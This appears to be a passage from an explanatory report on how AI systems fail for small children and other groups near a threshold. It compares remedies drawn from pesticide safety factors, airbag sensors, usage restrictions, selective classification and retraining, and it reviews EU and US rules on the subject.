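| Drive more slowly, halving the average injury | Severity | 110 | 550 |
| Halve the failure rate below 80 cm | Failure probability | 57 | 570 |
| Lower the threshold to 70 cm | Failure probability | 11 | 110 |

Lowering the threshold helps most, because so few toddlers are under 70 cm, but engineers may need months to find the cause and fix it. The company can change routes and speeds the same day. (Slower driving would also prevent some failures, which the table ignores.)

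### Margins for an unknown threshold

Toxicologists routinely set limits without knowing what dose would harm a child. They take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by ten, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again, because some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.1 mg per kilogram a day.

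According to CropLife America, a pesticide industry group, both factors were already usual when Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The Act added a third factor of ten for infants and children, which would lower the limit in this example to 0.01 mg. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says the extra factor accounts for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. The agency may use a different factor only if reliable data show that children would still be safe.

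EPA's *Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethrins and Pyrethroids* describes how the agency first cut the factor to three for pyrethroids, a common family of insecticides. After a further review in 2019, the agency dropped it. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* adds that the main calculation can often address the concern, for example by starting from the harm seen in young animals. The factor therefore largely compensates for missing evidence, which gives companies a reason to do the tests.

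An AI regulator could presume that a product fails children ten times as often as adults until the company shows otherwise. If a vehicle fails in 0.1% of encounters with adults, the presumed rate for toddlers would be 1%. The company would need about 1,000 independent runs with toddlers and no failures to lower the factor to three.

The burden of proof carries over well to AI, but the tenfold factor does not. The vehicle with an 80 cm threshold fails 22 times as often with toddlers as with other pedestrians, and 200 times as often with toddlers under 80 cm. The adult X-ray program's error rate for children aged two or under was roughly 9 to 26 times the 1–3% that its manufacturer reports for adults. A fixed factor works if sensitivity varies within a known range, and nobody has established such a range for AI failures.

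Toxicologists can also lower the dose, and eating less pesticide rarely harms a child. Lowering a car's speed works similarly. With the imaginary detector that recognizes people from about 22 times their height away, a car can go at most 44 km/h if it has to stop for a 70 cm child. Designing for a child half that height, as a margin for error, lowers the limit to 28 km/h. A tenfold margin would lower it to 9 km/h, which is too slow for normal driving.

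An X-ray program has no equivalent of a drug dose that can be lowered for safety, because reducing one kind of error increases the other. Lowering the threshold for flagging disease catches more disease but raises more false alarms, which can lead to needless scans and procedures.

### Airbags and small passengers

Early US airbags had to protect an unbelted dummy of an average-sized man in a 30 mph (48 km/h) crash, so they inflated with great force. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 people confirmed killed by airbags since 1990. Of these, 191 were children, and 39 of the 105 adults were women no taller than 62 inches (157 cm). Over roughly the same period, airbags saved an estimated 28,244 lives, about 95 for every death they caused, so the problem barely showed in overall death rates.

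In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), NHTSA concluded that the victims had all been very close to the airbag when it began to inflate. Height and age were only proxies for this closeness. Short drivers sat near the steering wheel, rear-facing seats put infants' heads next to the dashboard, and hard braking threw unbelted children forward. Most of the crashes were slow enough that the victims would probably have survived without an airbag.

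The first remedy was to reduce exposure. A national campaign urged parents to put children in the back seat, and NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 history of the problem, gives the results for 1995 to 2001:

| Age | In front seats, 1995 | In front seats, 2001 | Relative fall | Fall in airbag deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or under | 26% | 8% | 69% | About two thirds |
| 4 to 7 | 33% | 19% | 42% | Half |
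| 8 to 12 | 39% | 35% | 10% | Small |

Deaths fell most in the age groups that moved. The close match is partly luck, because the seating figures come from three states and other things changed over those years. More cars had passenger airbags, which would have raised deaths, and the newer airbags were gentler.

Making airbags gentler reduced the severity of the harm they caused. In 1998 and 1999 models, peak pressure was 13–16% lower than in earlier models, and the pressure rose 24–30% more slowly. Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had about a third of the airbag death rate of 1996 and 1997 models, though changes in behavior account for part of the drop.

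The 2000 rule let carmakers protect child passengers either by switching the airbag off when a child was in the seat or by making it inflate gently enough not to injure the child. All new light vehicles had to comply by September 2007, 14 years after NHTSA confirmed the first child death from an airbag. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in cars from the 2004 model year or later.

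### A remedy that creates a second threshold

Most carmakers chose to switch the airbag off, using a seat sensor that estimates the passenger's weight. This protects children only if the sensor classifies the passenger correctly, so it creates a second threshold, based on weight.

Under the 2000 rule, the airbag has to stay off for a six-year-old of up to 25.6 kg, or about 30 kg with a booster seat, and stay on for a small woman. Ivory and Ward (2014), in *Dangers Associated With In-Seat Occupant Sensing Systems*, give her weight as 46.3 kg. Seat sensors don't measure weight exactly, but NHTSA thought the gap between 30 and 46 kg was wide enough to settle most worries about a "gray zone". One supplier warned the agency that a tightly fastened belt over a child seat makes children harder to tell from adults. Jaguar warns in an owner's handbook that the airbag may occasionally switch on and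 off for a passenger of about 45 kg.

Ivory and Ward describe a 19-year-old woman of exactly the size the rule was written to protect. When her car hit a tree, the airbag stayed off because the sensor had classified her as a child. Her head struck the dashboard, causing permanent brain damage. When the engineers later put her in cars of the same model, the airbag switched on or off depending on how she placed her thighs. The case shows that passing the official test doesn't guarantee protection for a real person of the same size, although a single case can't show how often this happens.

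Moving the cutoff shifts the risk from one group to the other. Suppose the sensor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kg. With a cutoff of 38 kg, the airbag would wrongly be on for 5.5% of 30 kg children and wrongly be off for 5.5% of 46 kg women. Raising the cutoff to 42 kg would lower the error rate for the children to 0.8% but raise it for the women to 21%.

The right cutoff depends on how severe each kind of error is. *Airbags*, Mueller's overview for the IIHS, reports that belts alone reduce the risk of death in a frontal crash by 50%, and belts with an airbag by 61%. A belted woman whose airbag wrongly stays off is therefore about 28% more likely to die in such a crash than if it were on. For a child leaning on the dashboard, an airbag can turn a minor crash into a fatal one. This difference favors a fairly high cutoff, though that would leave some small women,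 who were also among the original victims, without an airbag's protection.

Classification has also failed in less predictable ways. In 2005 Hyundai recalled 231,160 vehicles that could classify a child seat as an adult if someone installed it just after an adult had sat there, according to the recall notice *Occupant classification system*. Transport Canada describes the opposite problem in Kia vehicles, which could classify an adult who was sitting incorrectly as a child or a small adult. Consumer Reports' *Honda and Acura Recall Nearly 100,000 Vehicles to Fix Airbag Sensors* covers a manufacturing defect that had already led Honda to recall more than 750,000 vehicles in 2024. Honda knew of no injuries. Despite these faults, the sensors and gentler airbags have been a great success, and Mueller says serious injuries from properly working airbags are rare.

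An automated vehicle with a special mode for toddlers would have the same problem. If it slowed down only when it recognized a toddler, it would not slow down for the ones it missed, who are the ones in danger. Slowing down beside every row of parked cars doesn't require it to recognize anyone. Gentler airbags don't depend on recognition either. Toyota pointed out to NHTSA that a weight sensor won't switch the airbag off for a child on an adult's lap, but a gentle airbag might still spare the child.

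### Restricting who can use a system

A label such as "adults only" reduces exposure if people follow it. Laborie and colleagues report that in 2022 only 6 of 196 radiology AI tools with US approval were specifically for children. That year the American College of Radiology warned about programs that sort X-rays and scans by urgency. A program trained on adults may miss a serious finding in a child and move the child down the list, so the child waits longer even though a radiologist eventually reads every image.

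US doctors may generally use a device outside its label, so a label alone may not stop them from running the program on children's images. Software can block those images more reliably. Image files normally include the patient's date of birth, so a hospital can stop the program from processing any infant's X-ray. Checking a recorded date of birth is much easier than estimating a passenger's weight from a seat.

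A strict adults-only rule would also deny the Korean X-ray program to many children over two, even though it works about as well for them as for adults once findings on heart size are excluded.

Even for the youngest children, restricting how doctors use the results may be better than banning the program. The program got nearly half of these children's abnormal X-rays wrong, but a night-shift doctor could still use its flags to decide which X-rays a radiologist should see first, as long as a radiologist also checks the rest promptly. The program could do serious harm if the doctor treated an unflagged X-ray as normal and sent the child home.

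Restrictions should also be specific to each product. Blocking medical questions in Zulu makes sense for a model that gets most of them wrong, such as Qwen3-32B. Blocking them in Gemini 3 Flash, which does nearly as well in Zulu as in English, could leave people who read only Zulu with no advice.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Instead of excluding a group, a developer can have the system hand over any case in which its confidence is low. Researchers call this selective classification. It lowers the failure rate if most of the system's errors occur in these low-confidence cases.

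Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested the idea on five datasets. Average accuracy on the remaining cases always rose as the models handed over more of them, but the worst-served groups gained less or even lost. In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another:

| Group | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy when answering half |
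|---|---|---|
| Worst-served | 65% | 75% |
| Next-worst | 77% | 95% |

Both groups improved, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The ratio of errors per answer between the worst-served group and the next group rose from 1.5 to five. In a task about hair color in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model handed over more cases, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

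A model can be confidently wrong about a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then miss the fluid in patients who have not been treated yet, who need the diagnosis most. The adult program made the same kind of confident error when it gave a healthy infant's thymus a score of 88 out of 100. A rule that sent only X-rays with middling scores to a radiologist would not have caught it.

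Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they first used worst-group training to make accuracy similar across groups, handing over uncertain cases improved results for every group. This method requires group labels in the training data, and the result suggests that the handover works best after developers have closed much of the accuracy gap.

The later paper *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) supports the warning. It tested a rule of this kind on income prediction. Accuracy improved, but the rate at which the model wrongly predicted a low income differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap between white men and Black women.

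*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the concern that members of under-represented groups may lose a system's help more often, because models are often less certain about them. Whether that hurts them depends on who takes over. A pediatric radiologist can be trusted to read an infant's X-ray, but an exhausted junior doctor at 3 a.m. may read it poorly. An evaluator should therefore compare the final decisions that the system and the human together produce for each group. Existing tests rarely do this, as *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out for medical imaging.

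Handing control to a person also takes time. A child who steps out from behind a parked car may be in the car's path within two seconds, too soon for a distracted passenger to take the wheel. When there is time and the hospital knows the patient's age, sending every infant's X-ray to a radiologist is safer than relying on the program to detect its own errors.

### Repairing the system

Adding children's images to the training data can produce large gains. The table, drawn from studies that Laborie and colleagues reviewed, shows how closely programs' outlines of organs overlapped with experts' before and after developers adapted the programs to children.

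| Outline | Patients | Adult version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs on X-rays | Under 2 | 36.8% | 86% |
| Lungs on X-rays | 2 to 10 | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| Lungs on X-rays | 11 to 17 | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Organs on CT scans | 2 or under | 7–65% | 79% or more |
| Brain regions on MRI scans | Children | 82% | 89% |
| Brain regions on MRI scans | Adults | 71.5% | 70.4% |

The youngest patients gained the most, as one would expect if the adult versions fail because of infant anatomy. The brain program lost about one point in adults when its developers retrained it on a mixture of adults and children, and 1.7 points when they used only children. The CT program showed no significant loss in adults. A hospital can avoid even a small loss by keeping both versions and choosing between them by the patient's age.

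Outlining an organ is easier than finding disease in it, and the evidence on finding disease is weaker. One pneumonia program trained almost entirely on adults had an AUROC of 0.74 in children, while programs trained on children scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same dataset. Some of that advantage may come from training on X-rays from the same hospital.

Changing the operating point takes less work than retraining, but the developer has to choose the group carefully. In the 2024 Korean study, the pneumothorax cutoff derived for children as a whole was 11, only slightly below the adult setting of 15 and well above the 3 that caught more cases in the youngest. A single setting for all children would mostly suit teenagers, who had most of the pneumothoraxes.

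Speech recognition has a similar problem with young voices. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words relative to the number spoken. For one model, wav2vec, the rate fell from 66.8% in kindergarten to 22.3% in grade 5, then jumped to 64.6% in grade 6. The paper attributes the jump to recordings that give the model less context, so the apparent age threshold comes from the test material. Fine-tuning on children's speech lowered the error rates, but they were still higher for younger children, and the jump remained.

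*Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) tested whether separate add-ons for each age group would do better than one add-on for all children. The separate add-ons reduced the word error rate only from 12.5% to 12.3%, and the rate was the same when the system had to guess the speaker's age from the recording. A wrong guess does little harm here, unlike in an airbag sensor, because the add-ons all perform about equally well. A remedy that classifies people is much safer when a mistake leads to a slightly worse result rather than no result.

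Extra training in a language can help a great deal without closing the gap. The small medical model that improved most clearly in the tests by Yang and colleagues still got more than a third of the questions wrong. After such a repair, the company should keep any restriction until tests with the affected group show that it is no longer needed.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A company that sells an X-ray program designed for adults therefore can't ignore the likelihood that hospitals will use it on children. The Act sets no maximum failure rate for any group, but it does require suitably representative data and, where appropriate, instructions that state how well the system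 performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 had postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties don't bind carmakers directly, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

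The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies largely on nonbinding guidance. Its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers test devices on data that represent the intended patients, report performance by subgroup, and explain known limitations to users. Separate guidance lets a company describe planned changes, such as retraining, in its original application. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the agreed tests, which could speed up repairs for children.

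An older FDA guidance document divides pediatric patients into newborns, infants, children and adolescents, which is more useful than a single category for everyone under 18. US law also requires applications for the highest-risk devices to describe any groups of children who have the condition the device is meant for. But this requirement doesn't apply to most radiology AI, which companies bring to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing product.

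Neither the EU nor the US rules include anything like the pesticide law's presumption that children are at greater risk until reliable data show otherwise. A company can test a program only on adults and label it for adults, and a US hospital can still use it on a baby.
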